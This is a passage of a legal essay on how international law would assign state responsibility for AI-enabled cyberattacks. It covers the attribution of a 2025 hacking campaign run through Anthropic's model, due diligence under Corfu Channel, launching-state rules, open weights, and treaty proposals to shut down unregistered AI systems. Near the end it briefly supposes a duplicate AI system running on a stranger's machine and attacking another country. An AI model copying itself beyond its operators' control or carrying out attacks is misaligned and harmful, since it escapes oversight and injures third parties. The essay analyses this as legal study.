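"State-sponsored" is an intelligence term that doesn't match any of the legal tests. If the hackers were officers of a Chinese ministry or the army, Article 4 would apply even if they had disobeyed orders. If they were contractors, the complainant would need evidence that officials had instructed them or had effective control of this operation. Money, training and a shared list of interests would probably not be enough, just as US funding and training of the contras did not make the United States responsible for the contras' acts. Because China denies involvement, it also hasn't adopted the hackers' conduct as its own.

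Anthropic could see the accounts, the prompts and the hours when people typed them. Those records can support a conclusion about who the users were, but they are unlikely to show a chain of command. Some security researchers criticized Anthropic's public report for omitting the technical details outsiders would need to check its conclusion. A government with intercepted messages might be able to prove more, but it would have to reveal them.

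Proving that China was behind the attacks would still not prove a breach, because international law has no general ban on espionage. A red line against autonomous cyberattacks would add a ban, but China could reply that the attacks were not autonomous because its people had chosen the targets and approved the main steps.

The United States hosted the company that ran the service, and perhaps the service itself. Under *Corfu Channel*, the victims' governments would have to show that the US government knew about the attacks and let them continue. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September, investigated for about ten days, closed accounts as it found them, and informed the authorities. Anthropic's knowledge does not count as the US government's, so the United States is hard to fault on these facts.

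| Rule | British tests | November 2025 campaign |
|---|---|---|
| State organ | AISI ran the agents, which it admits | The hackers held posts in China's government or armed forces |
| Instructions or control | Not needed | Chinese officials directed this operation |
| Due diligence | Britain took too few precautions | China knew of the group, or the United States of the accounts, and did too little |
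| Space activities | A British body carried out the activity | The users were based in China, or the service counts as an American activity |
| Launching states | Actual damage | Actual damage, and that an American company trained and hosted the model |
| National implementation | Britain had no adequate rules for such tests | China or the United States had no adequate law against such attacks |

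Victims would find the launching-state rule the easiest to use, but governments would find it the hardest to accept. If a bank in a third country were harmed, its government could claim the bank's whole loss from the United States, which would then have to seek a contribution from China. The United States would be paying for an operation aimed partly at American companies. But it is also one of the few governments that could make Anthropic look harder for users who run such operations.

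A further obstacle is that the ICJ can hear a case only if the states involved have consented, and neither the United States nor China accepts its general jurisdiction. The court also refuses to judge one state if it would first have to decide whether an absent state had broken the law, so a claim that the United States had assisted a breach by China would fail unless China took part. A red-line treaty would therefore need its own tribunal, or at least a body that can publish findings.

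### Weights with no address

These rules become harder to apply when somebody downloads open weights and runs them on unknown machines. Chesterman (2021), who proposes an international AI agency to enforce global red lines, warns that it may be impossible to link a harmful system to any particular jurisdiction. An injured state would need to know where the system was hosted to rely on *Corfu Channel*, and who deployed it to hold a company's home state responsible.

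That leaves the state where the model was trained, which investigators can often identify from the model's behavior. That state can do little once the model is published, so its duty has to apply earlier. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), for example, proposes a treaty that would require strict oversight of training above a compute threshold and allow a network of AI safety institutes to pause it.

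The outcome could then depend on dates. Under Article 14, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event happens, and under Article 13, the state must already be bound by the duty at the time of its act. Suppose Marram publishes its weights in 2027, its government joins the treaty in 2028, and an anonymous copy attacks a hospital in 2029. The government could not be at fault for having allowed the publication, but it might be at fault for what it failed to do after joining, such as warning other states or making download sites remove the weights.

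Under the law of the sea, any country's warships may board a ship without a nationality. States could agree on a similar rule for unregistered AI systems, allowing any state that finds one to shut it down on its own territory and ask others to do the same. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* contains a related idea. It treats a ban on helping others build superintelligence as too weak on its own, so it also requires each party to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent superintelligence anywhere. The duty not to impede could become dangerous if one state claimed the right to disable servers in another, so a treaty would have to limit which measures count as reasonable.

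International lawyers have only begun to address these questions. In Just Security, *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* (Koh and Walton, 2026) calls for urgent legal efforts to regulate AI, and *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) followed two months later.

Any rule they choose for host countries will need an exception. The duplicate in Quayside's case runs on the stranger's machine, so the host country is the one making the complaint. Holding that country responsible for receiving the duplicate would be absurd. But if its government knows about the duplicate and leaves it running for a month, and the duplicate then attacks a fifth country, that government is in much the same position as Albania.
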